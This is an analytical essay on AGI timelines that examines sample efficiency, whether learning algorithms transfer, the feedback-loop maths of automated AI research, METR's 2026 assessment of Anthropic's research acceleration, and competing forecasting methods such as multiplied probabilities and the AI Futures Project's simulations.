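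A trend in efficiency measures how few resources AI needs to do what it can already do, which does not necessarily measure progress towards continual learning. Ho and colleagues extended their capability trend to October 2028 and forecast AI that can complete tasks that take people about 17 weeks, with a range of 2.6 to 30 weeks. The forecast is about benchmark-like tasks, and a model might reach that level by working longer and more carefully, without retaining anything it learned after the task ended.

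### A simple model of missing ideas

Suppose AGI needs k more ideas, each as important as the Transformer, and researchers find such ideas at random at an average rate of λ per year. The average wait for all of them is:

average wait = k/λ

If AGI needs two ideas and researchers find one every four years on average, λ is 0.25 and the average wait is eight years. The actual wait could differ greatly, because the standard deviation is √k/λ, or 5.7 years. The chance of having all k ideas within t years is:

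P = 1 − e^(−λt) × [1 + λt + (λt)²/2! + … + (λt)^(k−1)/(k−1)!]

For k = 1, only the 1 remains inside the brackets. The next table compares a rate of one idea every four years with a rate of one idea a year, which automated research might allow.

| Ideas needed | Average wait, λ = 0.25 | Chance within 5 years | Average wait, λ = 1 | Chance within 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 100% | None | 100% |
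| 1 | 4 years | 71% | 1 year | 99% |
| 2 | 8 years | 36% | 2 years | 96% |
| 4 | 16 years | 4% | 4 years | 73% |

These rates are illustrative, and nobody knows k. Charlie O'Neill of the AI company Baseten described the same uncertainty to Patel as not knowing how far the Transformer and RL are from the best learner that could run on a chip. If the four values of k in the table are equally likely, the chance of having every idea within five years is 53% at the lower rate. Much of the disagreement about AGI timelines could therefore come from different beliefs about k, even among people who agree about the pace of research.

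The faster rate applies only once AI can do the research. If AI takes two years to reach that point and two ideas are needed, the average wait for both is about 3.5 years, with an 86% chance of finding them within five. Teams can also work on separate problems at the same time. If four teams each need four years on average to solve a different problem, the last finishes after 8.3 years on average, compared with 16 if the problems were solved one after another.

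How much automation would raise λ is uncertain. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

With the same computing power, a fourfold increase in progress would take about 12 times as much research labour, because 12^0.55 is roughly 4.

AI research has already accelerated somewhat. Tadepalli notes that METR attributes 80% of the past year's speed-up in Anthropic's research to AI, but argues that the true share is below 50% after accounting for growth in research compute. Outsiders can hardly settle the question because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and much of this evidence had several plausible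 interpretations.

AI might also speed up ordinary research more than it speeds up the search for new learning algorithms. AI can already write code and run experiments, which is most useful for testing many small improvements. Finding a different kind of algorithm may depend more on choosing an idea that looks unpromising and persisting with it. Gundlach and colleagues point out that an idea that helps only at large scale may look useless in a small test, so running thousands of small experiments could miss it.

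Inventing a new algorithm could even slow the next discovery for a while. Davidson, writing for Forethought, observes that models understand the Transformer partly because people have written millions of posts, tutorials and programs about it. A new algorithm has no such literature. An AI that matches human researchers on familiar methods may therefore fall behind them on its own invention until it generates enough explanations and examples to train its successor. In the model above, λ would dip after each major idea. This slowdown should shrink as AI gets better at learning from a single paper.

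### Four routes to sample efficiency

Davidson expects automated researchers to match or exceed human sample efficiency by the end of a software intelligence explosion. Success on any one of four broad routes might be enough.

- **Training from scratch.** Researchers could find a training algorithm that builds a capable network from much less data. Human brains suggest that such an algorithm is possible.
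- **In-context learning.** Models could learn whole jobs in the way they now pick up a new notation, provided that they can build new concepts as they work.
- **Synthetic data.** An AI could turn a small amount of real data into much more practice, for example by generating variations or simulating a workplace.
- **A new paradigm.** If neural networks of the current kind cannot learn efficiently enough, many AI researchers could search for a different approach in parallel.

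Davidson is least sure about training from scratch, because it is unclear how far the sample efficiency of language-model training has improved over time. The sixfold annual gain measures savings in computing power, and an algorithm that performs fewer calculations per example may still need just as many examples. A 200,000-fold gap would close in about seven years if sample efficiency improved sixfold a year, and in almost 18 years if it doubled each year.

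In-context learning has the best recent evidence, since GPT-6 Astra learned the rules of unfamiliar worlds while using them. Synthetic data has worked well in Atari games and for some robots, but less well where nobody can check whether the invented examples are realistic. The new-paradigm route is the hardest to assess because it relies on expecting a large search to succeed. The four routes are not fully independent, since progress on all of them would suffer if AI turned out to be poor at original research.

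### Whether learning algorithms transfer

An algorithm that AI develops inside a data centre may not work on real jobs. Davidson's main reply is that learning algorithms, unlike trained networks, transfer well, because developers can run the same algorithm on data from a different field.

AlphaZero is the clearest example of one learning method working on several problems, having mastered chess, shogi and Go. However, all three are two-player games with fixed rules, full information and a definite result. StarCraft II hides much of the map and requires players to act continuously, and DeepMind built a substantially different system, AlphaStar, to play it. AlphaZero's success is strong evidence that a method can transfer between similar problems, but much weaker evidence that it can transfer from games to office work.

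The Transformer made a bigger jump, from language to images, sound and robot control, but it did not learn efficiently in these new fields. When Google researchers applied Transformers to images in 2020, they found that older convolutional networks, whose design takes account of how nearby pixels relate, did better with moderate amounts of data. Transformers overtook them only when trained on much more. An algorithm can therefore work in a new field and still need a great deal of data there, which is the problem Davidson hopes such an algorithm will solve.

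Human learning is the most impressive case of transfer, since it evolved on the savanna but also works for physics. It shows that one learning system can be both general and efficient. It is less helpful as evidence that an algorithm developed on tidy digital problems in a data centre would work in the messy physical world, because human learning transferred in the other direction. Our ancestors faced a varied physical and social world, and people later used the same abilities for abstract subjects, which teachers and textbook writers adapted to human minds.

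In Davidson's test procedure, researchers would develop a learning method on some digital tasks, try it on very different ones and a few real-world tasks, and repeat until the method transferred well. Unlike evolution, developers would be aiming for transfer and could measure it directly. They could also use AI to create far more varied tasks than exist now, including imitations of real jobs. The procedure judges a method by how fast it learns, so a network could pass even if it started out knowing nothing about accounting.

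### Objections to the transfer argument

Davidson's examples are all successes. People remember AlphaZero and the Transformer because they proved widely useful, and easily forget methods that worked in only one field. Convolutional networks were excellent at recognising images but never became the standard for language. A fair test would take all the learning methods that looked promising in one field and count how many did well in distant ones. Davidson partly anticipates this objection by limiting the claim to algorithms that don't look highly specialised, but researchers may not recognise a specialised algorithm until it fails in another field.

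Testing could introduce the same selection error. If researchers try 1,000 methods and 2% pass the transfer test by luck, they will have 20 apparent successes even if none of the methods is general. Repeatedly revising a method makes this worse, because the method gradually adapts to the tests. Researchers can reduce the risk by keeping some whole fields hidden until the end, but each hidden field is useful only once or a few times.

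Digital tasks also lack physical feedback. A program can run again from the same starting point, usually gives its result within seconds and does not wear out. A robot that breaks a glass cannot try again with the same glass, and may have seen only part of what caused the accident. An algorithm chosen because it works on digital tasks might depend on fast, repeatable trials without its designers noticing. Davidson's few real-world tasks would catch some of these failures, but they are slow to run, which would limit how often researchers could revise the method.

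This objection is much stronger for a robot plumber than for an accountant. Much intellectual work happens on computers, so an algorithm that transferred well between digital tasks could bring AGI even if it failed in the physical world. Jobs such as negotiation or management are harder cases that fall in between. The work may be entirely on a screen, but the feedback comes from people, who respond slowly and cannot be reset for another attempt.

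## Experiment speed when AI does AI research

In AI research, unlike management and negotiation, computers supply most of the feedback. An AI can change how a small model learns, train it and measure the result without waiting for a customer or a patient. An AI that could do all of this work would be designing its own successor, and many forecasts of early AGI depend on how fast that process would run.

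### The feedback loop and its condition

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes a feedback loop. As AI systems get better and faster at AI research, they enlarge the research workforce, which then builds better systems. Leading companies employ thousands of researchers. If AI matched top experts at today's running costs, one company's existing chips could run the equivalent of at least millions. More efficient software would let the same chips run even more.

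Improvements also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. The balance between the two effects depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input (all the research done so far). Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. But if AI does all the research, it also leaves twice as many researchers on the same chips, so the next doubling takes

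2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last. Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1. The table assumes that the first doubling takes four months.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 0.72 | 6 days | 14 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 6 weeks | 25 months |
| 1.0 | 1 | 4 months | 40 months |
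| 0.6 | 1.59 | 21 years | 57 years |

Chan and colleagues cite estimates by Ho and Whitfill that put r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. They calculate that if r stayed that high and no other bottleneck appeared, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about 18 months.

Progress accelerates much more gradually at the lower end of the range than at the upper end. In the simple formula, progress becomes ten times as fast after a 130-fold gain in efficiency if r is 1.9, but only after a millionfold gain if r is 1.2. Nobody knows whether software can improve a millionfold on fixed chips, or whether r would stay above 1 for that long.

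Estimates of r from past data may also be too high, because developers were buying more chips throughout the period. Suppose cumulative research doubled five times while efficiency doubled six times, which gives an r of 1.2. Three of those six efficiency doublings might have come from methods that became more valuable only because training runs grew, as the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM did. In that case, research alone produced three doublings, and r is 0.6. The lower figure would apply to a software intelligence explosion, which happens on a roughly fixed stock of chips. Halving an r of 1.9 would give 0.95, which is just too low for acceleration.

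Davidson expects a much smaller correction. In the invented example described earlier, it removes 23% of the gain, measured on a logarithmic scale. A 23% reduction would lower 1.9 to about 1.5, which still gives a strong acceleration, but would lower 1.2 to 0.92.

### Experimental compute

Researchers have to test an idea for a better algorithm by training a model with it, which uses experimental compute. If a company has a hundred times as many researchers but the same number of chips, each researcher gets a hundredth as many chips as before. How much this matters depends on whether careful thought can replace experiments.

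Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this. They assume that algorithms improve at the rate

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F^λ

A is the quality of the algorithms and θ is a constant. The exponent φ shows how past progress affects further progress, and λ is lower when researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's efforts. F is the effective amount of research, which combines research compute K with labour L:

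F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here γ is the weight on compute. The crucial number is σ, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily labour can replace compute. The next table shows how F changes if labour grows a hundredfold, compute stays the same and both have equal weight.

| σ | Effective research after a hundredfold increase in labour |
|---|---|
| 0 | No increase |
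| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 1 | 10 times |
| 2.58 | 35 times |

When σ is above 1, a software intelligence explosion requires φ + λ to exceed 1 or, equivalently, r to exceed 1, where r is here λ/(1 − φ). When σ is below 1, F cannot exceed a fixed ceiling, so an explosion requires φ itself to exceed 1. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible, because a constant number of human researchers would then be enough to cause an explosion.

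In between, at σ = 1, the condition becomes (1 − γ) × r > 1. Greenblatt's formula for software progress is an example, with a labour weight (1 − γ) of 0.55, so r would have to exceed about 1.8. If the estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 count compute as part of research input, only the very top of that range meets the condition.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Each of their 27 observations covers one company in one year and records its headcount, wages, the price of renting chips and the compute used for training. If compute can easily replace labour, a company should buy much more compute per employee when compute gets cheaper relative to wages. The data showed this pattern strongly, with a σ of 2.58. On this evidence, compute would not be a serious bottleneck.

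Their second specification replaces research compute with the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. As those models grow, each such experiment needs more compute. The estimate of σ falls to −0.10. σ cannot be negative in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra large experiments.

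The two results differ because the price of compute fell while the price of a large experiment rose, even relative to wages. Over the same period, companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute. If the relevant input is raw compute, they were buying more of something that had become cheaper, so compute was replacing labour. If the relevant input is large experiments, they were spending more on something that had become more expensive, which suggests that they could not do without it.

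The data cannot show which specification is right, and they are especially weak for the second. The companies do not publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumes that the number of large experiments never changed. It also puts almost the same quantity on both sides of the second equation, which leaves little independent information about σ. They warn that this estimate "could be badly wrong" if the ratio of research compute to training compute has changed a lot.

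Chan and colleagues therefore treat the question as open. Small experiments may be a poor guide to what works in the largest models, but researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small experiments, and automated researchers might find better ways to do so. If tests at a thousandth of full size were reliable, a company could run a thousand of them with the compute needed for one full-size test. That would be a large one-off gain, but it would not remove the ceiling in Whitfill and Wu's second specification.

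OpenAI's figures suggest that its researchers want to run more experiments than their chips allow. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter in August 2026 was the highest since tracking began in January 2025. The company's supply of compute had also grown, so AI agents may not be the only cause. That month, new security rules restricted work on OpenAI's Astra models, and the number of chips assigned to those models fell by 59% in a week. Researchers quickly moved most of the freed chips to other models, so the total in use for this kind of training barely changed. OpenAI expects that compute may become a more important limit as other bottlenecks shrink.

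### Training runs that take months

Some of the delay comes from steps that must happen one after another. Chan and colleagues note that a training run can take three months or more, so a company that had to finish one model before starting the next could produce only about four generations a year. In the earlier table, with r at 1.2, every doubling from the fourth onwards takes less than three months. The loop could keep up that pace only if developers stopped waiting for full training runs to finish.

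They can do this by repeatedly improving the same model through post-training, as they already do, or by using more efficient methods to reach the same capability in a shorter training run. But an improvement to pre-training, such as a replacement for the Transformer, still needs a new run before the AI researchers benefit from it. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence of how far either method can go.

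### Two ways data could slow the loop

Davidson expects two data shortages once AI is improving itself. The first is a lack of human writing about techniques that AI has just invented. The AI's existing knowledge helps less when a technique is more unusual.

The second concerns the quality of training data. A developer can improve this data by hiring experts who are better than the model, but no such experts exist once the model surpasses the best of them. Chan and colleagues likewise expect people to struggle to produce useful demonstrations for superhuman systems.

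Davidson still expects progress to accelerate and expects the slowdown to be less than a factor of two. An AI can write about its own inventions for its successor and look for learning algorithms that need fewer examples. Reinforcement learning could also take an AI past the best experts at tasks where a computer can score the results. For instance, a model can try many ways to speed up a training program and learn from the fastest version, even if no person could have written it.

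A constant slowdown would leave the acceleration intact. If every doubling took twice as long as in the table, ten doublings at r = 1.2 would take 50 months instead of 25, but each would still be 11% shorter than the last. A growing slowdown is more serious. At r = 1.2, lengthening each doubling by a further 12% would cancel the acceleration completely. The slowdown would reach a factor of two after six doublings, so even a delay of the size Davidson considers could hold progress at a steady pace until efficiency had risen 64-fold. At r = 1.9, the same delay would hardly matter, because six doublings would otherwise make progress seven times as fast.

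The slowdown could grow because each new technique may be further from anything people have written about, and each gain in data quality may take more attempts than the last. These attempts also use chips, and an AI that runs thousands of experiments to learn about its own invention is making up for missing data with experimental compute, so the data and compute bottlenecks could worsen together. A more efficient learning algorithm would ease both, which is why Davidson's conclusion depends so heavily on AI finding one early.

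### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best outside evidence on whether progress has begun to accelerate comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

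METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measure was Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

| Basis | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate from the index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
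| Other reasonable ways of analysing the index | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Range that would not surprise METR | About 1.3 to 3 times |

METR offers two explanations for why the figure is lower when all developers' models are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models. Most of the tasks also have clear answers, so the doubling may not extend to messier work.

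Anthropic said its redactions removed confidential information that could help other AI developers. The redactions matter most for the question of bottlenecks. METR observed no bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding. METR's judgement still carries some weight, because its staff saw the evidence and had not expected such a large acceleration. But outsiders can't check, for example, whether METR examined how Anthropic's experimental compute had grown.

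### How much faster the researchers must be working

If AI has doubled the pace of overall progress, it must have sped up the researchers by far more. Cotra (2026) works through the calculation in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

Progress comes from algorithms and training compute. If compute grows at its old pace, algorithms have to provide all the acceleration. If a is the yearly contribution of algorithms and c is that of compute, both on a logarithmic scale, then doubling total yearly progress requires algorithms to improve 2 + c/a times as fast as before. With the previous section's estimates of a sixfold yearly gain from algorithms and 4.1-fold yearly growth in compute, this comes to 2.8. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.

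Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and experimental compute stays on its old trend, the speed-up in labour must be the square of the speed-up in algorithms, so making algorithms improve 2 to 3 times faster takes a labour speed-up of 4 to 9 times. Cotra raises this to about 10 times, because a year of faster progress has already used up more of the easy ideas. Her figure is close to the speed-up of about 12 times that Anthropic's staff informally report for their own work.

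Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects to the assumption about experimental compute. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the main explanation, but not faster growth in compute for experiments. A company whose researchers had become more productive would have good reason to give them more chips. In Greenblatt's model, doubling the usual growth rate of Anthropic's experimental compute would by itself make overall progress 1.24 times as fast.

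Tadepalli also doubts the staff's reports, which came from informal Slack polls that people answered with emoji. The polls were meant to measure serial labour acceleration. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines a fourfold acceleration as AI help that is as useful to a company as having staff who, without AI, did all their work four times faster, including meetings and thinking as well as coding. Someone who finished one report five times faster may give that figure for their whole job, even if many other tasks went no faster.

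Tadepalli calculates that even a sevenfold acceleration would imply that Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its experimental compute, than its best models, which is implausible. When OpenAI asked its own researchers about a similar trade-off, according to Tadepalli, the median researcher said they would give up 30% of their team's compute, or 40% of its headcount, to keep using the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2.

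Greenblatt's formula converts the answer about compute into a labour acceleration s, by finding the speed-up that would exactly make up for the lost chips:

s^0.55 = (1/0.7)^0.45, so s ≈ 1.3

An acceleration of this size would speed up overall progress by only 10 to 12%. Tadepalli expects the true effect to be somewhat larger.

The survey probably understates what AI contributes. It compares the latest models with GPT-5.2, which was already useful for programming, rather than with no AI. It also reports the median, while much of the benefit may go to a minority. In August, OpenAI's median researcher used over $600 of AI a day at market prices, and the top tenth used more than $7,000 each.

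Another estimate comes from code output. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view, calculates that this implies a labour acceleration of more than twofold, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old.

| Evidence | Labour acceleration |
|---|---|
| Anthropic staff, informal polls | About 12 times |
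| Cotra, from the doubling of progress | About 10 times |
| Kwa, from the amount of code | More than 2 times |
| OpenAI staff survey, as converted by Tadepalli | About 1.3 times |

Cotra's calculation assumes that AI caused the acceleration, so the figure is not independent evidence that it did. Tadepalli's two effects together give a speed-up of about 1.4, which matches METR's estimate for all developers but is well below the 1.9 for Anthropic alone. A labour acceleration of two or three times, combined with more chips, would fit most of this evidence. In that case, much of the acceleration comes from buying hardware, and it would weaken if the supply of chips stopped growing.

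Google DeepMind's recent success is also evidence against a very large speedup from AI. Tadepalli notes that the company's new Gemini models do extremely well on benchmarks, although many people had assumed that its internal models were weaker than those of OpenAI and Anthropic. If better internal models made research many times faster, a company with weaker ones should have fallen further behind.

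Progress can also double without becoming self-sustaining. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* defines a self-sustaining acceleration as one that continues with no growth in human staff or computing power. It roughly estimates that this would require each additional point on Epoch AI's capability index to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Since coding agents arrived, each point has made it about 9% more productive. Over ten points, that compounds to a 2.4-fold gain, compared with the fourfold gain required.

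The calculation dates from September 2026, before METR's assessment, and the return seems to be rising. But the 9% comes from speed-ups that engineers reported. If they exaggerate as much as Tadepalli suspects, AI research is further from the threshold than the calculation implies.

### From mathematics to AI research

In November 2026, Patel became much more confident that progress would be rapid, largely because AI had advanced so quickly in mathematics. Patel expects AI development to follow the same course. This argument is persuasive to the extent that AI development shares the features that made mathematics easy to automate.

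AI research takes place almost entirely on computers and offers clear measures of success. One is the computing power needed to match the prediction error of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. That requirement had fallen 700-fold by 2026, and an AI can try a change to the training method and see whether it falls further. According to Chan and colleagues, AI companies also have a strong commercial incentive to automate this research and better data on it than on anyone else's work.

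But checking an experiment is harder than checking a proof. A proof-checking program can verify each logical step, usually with little computing, and a correct proof stays correct. An AI experiment uses chips, and its result varies with chance, such as the random weights a network starts with. An improvement half as large takes about four times as many runs to detect. The result may also fail to hold in a larger model. A company choosing between two research directions may learn only months later whether it chose well.

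RL therefore suits some parts of AI research much better than others. In METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues tested public models on tasks that require judgement. One task was to design new tests of AI, and METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. But they continued to improve exponentially on tasks that a computer can check.

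OpenAI's AI agents perform unevenly even on well-defined research work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they completed 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours. They did well at monitoring training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a trained model). A computer can test code, so these failures show that a task can be hard for AI even when its result is easy to check.

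People also still direct most of the longer work. At OpenAI, over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up a tiny part of what the agents wrote. OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an automated research intern, which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction. It aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

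Chan and colleagues, however, cite studies in which AI was better than experts, in some situations, at predicting which ideas would succeed and which next steps were worth taking. A company could train AI in this skill using records of its own past experiments, which show whether each idea worked. But those records mostly cover ideas that somebody thought worth testing, and they contain few results from the largest training runs.

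Mathematics also shows that AI can make a lot of progress without good judgement about everything. If an AI can generate thousands of ideas and test each one with little compute, it needs only a few good ones. How well this works in AI research depends on how much small experiments can reveal, which is still unsettled.

### What AI researchers name as constraints

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers from leading companies, universities and elsewhere. Compute came up as a limiting factor in 11 interviews and data in five. Some of those who named compute saw it as an engineering problem that more investment would solve, while others thought physical limits could prevent explosive growth. One researcher at a leading company saw no limit on self-improvement "other than maybe data".

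Fifteen of the researchers distinguished coming up with ideas from carrying them out, and often expected the former to be harder to automate. Two said the difficulty is validation, because AI can already produce plenty of ideas but has trouble telling good ones from bad. A doctoral student said this may be hard to learn because most research ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, while models tend to learn what is typical of their data. Even experts with decades of experience struggle to recognise the exceptional ones.

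Researchers at leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through steady improvement, while academics more often expected obstacles that would require new concepts. People at the companies have seen more of the recent progress, but people who believe in rapid progress are also more likely to work there, and the companies want to impress investors.

These numbers are counts of how often a subject came up, so they do not show how many researchers would have agreed if asked directly. The 182 people Field and colleagues invited were not a random sample. The interviews took place in August and September 2025, before the acceleration that METR measured. AI agents have since taken over much of the coding and running of experiments, but METR's tests of judgement suggest that validation was still a weakness more than a year later.

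## How the bottlenecks change a forecast

A forecaster has to decide how to combine a list of bottlenecks into a date. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders multiply the chances of getting past each obstacle by 2043. The AI Futures Project adds up the time that successive stages of progress will take. People who agree about every bottleneck can still reach very different forecasts if they combine them differently.

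### Ten probabilities multiplied together

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders divide the arrival of "transformative AGI", which must also be able to do physical work, into ten events. They estimate the chance of each event, assuming the earlier ones happen.

| Event by 2043 | Chance | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AI learns faster than people do | 40% | 24% |
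| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% | 0.67% |
| War does not derail progress | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% | 0.42% |
| A severe depression does not derail progress | 95% | 0.40% |

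Someone who is sure that researchers will find the algorithms and a fast way to train them can set the first two chances to 100%, which raises the result from 0.4% to 1.7%. Setting the running-cost chance to 100% as well raises it to 10.4%. The cost estimate therefore reduces the forecast by a factor of about six, compared with about four for missing algorithms and slow learning combined.

The remaining pessimism is mostly about robots, mass production and derailment rather than what AI can learn. The estimated chance of achieving both the robots and the mass production is 28%, and the chance of avoiding all five kinds of derailment is 38%. If AGI only has to do intellectual work, it doesn't need robots, and the overall probability rises from 10.4% to 17%. If a small number of working systems is also enough, mass production isn't needed either, and the probability rises to 38%.

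### Running costs then and now

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders based the 16% on the human brain, which they estimated performs 10^20 to 10^21 operations per second. They thought 2023 computer hardware was about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than a brain and would improve at most 100-fold in 15 years. AGI would then be cheap enough only if it needed no more than a thousandth of the brain's computing power. They put an 80% chance on AGI needing between a ten-thousandth of the brain's computing power and 10,000 times as much. A bell curve fitted to that range on a logarithmic scale gives a 17% chance of a thousandth or less, close to their 16%.

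On these assumptions, running an AI that needed as much computing power as a brain would have cost roughly $2.5 million an hour in 2023. Companies now buy skilled AI work for far less. In August 2026, OpenAI's median researcher used about $25 worth of AI an hour around the clock, at market prices, and each researcher in the top tenth used at least $290 worth. These sums usually pay for several AI agents at once.

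The comparison is imperfect, because no current AI can do a researcher's whole job, and one that could might need much more computing power. Still, the heaviest users pay about 12 times the $25 limit, not 100,000 times. If the cost of running a given capability fell sixfold a year, as the estimates of algorithmic progress suggest training costs do, a 12-fold gap would close in less than 17 months. The 16% now looks much too low, at least for work on a computer. Replacing it with 80% and treating the first two steps as certain gives a result of 8.3%.

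### Objections to multiplying

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that any method that multiplies ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". They answer two objections.

One objection is that the events depend on each other. For example, success with AGI algorithms would attract money for chip factories. If two events each have a 50% chance, both happen 25% of the time when they are unrelated, but 50% of the time when they always occur together. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reply that their estimates already allow for this. They assume that a world on track for AGI would build factories and power plants far faster than today's world. They also think some risks would increase, because a country that saw a rival invent AGI might start a war out of fear for its exports and military power.

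The other objection is that the world could reach the same result by skipping some of the steps. They reply that they kept the steps general and didn't assume any particular algorithm. Their one firm technical assumption, which seems safe, is that AGI will run on transistors made in expensive factories.

These are good answers, but a single probability for each step still leaves out when the step happens. If the right algorithms arrived in 2028, an AI that took ten years to learn its job would still be ready before 2043, so it would not need to learn faster than people. An early arrival also leaves less time for disruptions. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect a severe depression about once in 200 years, so the chance of one is about 10% over 20 years but only 2% over four.

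A forecast can also give AGI low odds by one date and high odds by a somewhat later one. Suppose AGI faces three unrelated obstacles, and each has a 50% chance of disappearing in any five-year period. The chance that all three are gone is 12.5% after five years, 42% after ten and 82% after 20. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give substantially higher odds for the years after 2043.

### Adding durations instead

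A model that adds durations asks how long each stage takes:

date of AGI = today + time for stage 1 + time for stage 2 + …

When stages overlap, the longest chain of dependent steps determines when AGI arrives. Suppose a superhuman AI researcher arrives in September 2027, and developers start gathering data about other jobs only then. In the earlier example, with 1,000 people recording their work, one round of recording, training and testing took eight months and five rounds took 40 months. AGI would then arrive in May 2028 if the first round succeeded, or in January 2031 if it took five. If developers started in December 2026 instead, one round would end before the AI researcher arrived and cause no delay, while five would end in April 2030.

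In this kind of model, a bottleneck delays AGI by no more than its own length, but even a short delay can greatly change the probability that AGI arrives before a given deadline. An eight-month delay hardly changes a forecast of "around 2028", yet it could change the arrival of AGI before 2028 from likely to unlikely.

### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project runs many simulations of AI progress with different assumptions and records when each simulation reaches certain milestones. The first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. The superhuman AI researcher comes next, followed by top-expert-dominating AI.

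To date the Automated Coder, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, mainly extrapolate uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes programmers. They assume that uplift minus one grows exponentially:

time needed = doubling time × log₂((final uplift − 1) / (present uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a final uplift of 20. That requires 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. The full model also accounts for AI speeding up its own development, which makes the date earlier.

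The model covers the step from superhuman AI researcher to top-expert-dominating AI in much less detail. It tracks the AI's research taste and assumes that skill at other work rises with it, instead of representing law, medicine or management separately. One parameter sets how far the AI's research taste must exceed the best human researcher's for the AI to count as top-expert-dominating. The AI Futures Project calls this conversion "very rough". The model also assumes that training data improves in proportion to algorithms, so it cannot represent a field with good algorithms but no data.

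The forecasters correct for such omissions by hand. In December 2025 Lifland moved a median for the Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and for data bottlenecks. These adjustments delayed the slow end of the forecast much more. The date by which the Automated Coder had a 90% chance of arriving moved from 2062 to 2085.

In August 2026 Halstead adjusted the simulations for serial time. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gives each simulation a 25% chance of having to take at least six months to get from the Automated Coder to top-expert-dominating AI, because real research may contain slow steps that the model leaves out. Halstead also capped this period at ten, five or two years in many simulations, on the grounds that AI would speed up chip production. The model itself now includes the time needed to train a new AI before anyone can benefit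 from a better algorithm, which makes very fast progress less likely.

### The estimates of November 2026

METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, which led Lifland and colleagues to revise their forecasts within three months. They calculated from this finding that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of the model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November 2026. The group then used several methods to estimate when the superhuman AI researcher would arrive.

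| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rate of improvement in research taste | July to September 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI performs | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per point on a capability index | July to December 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
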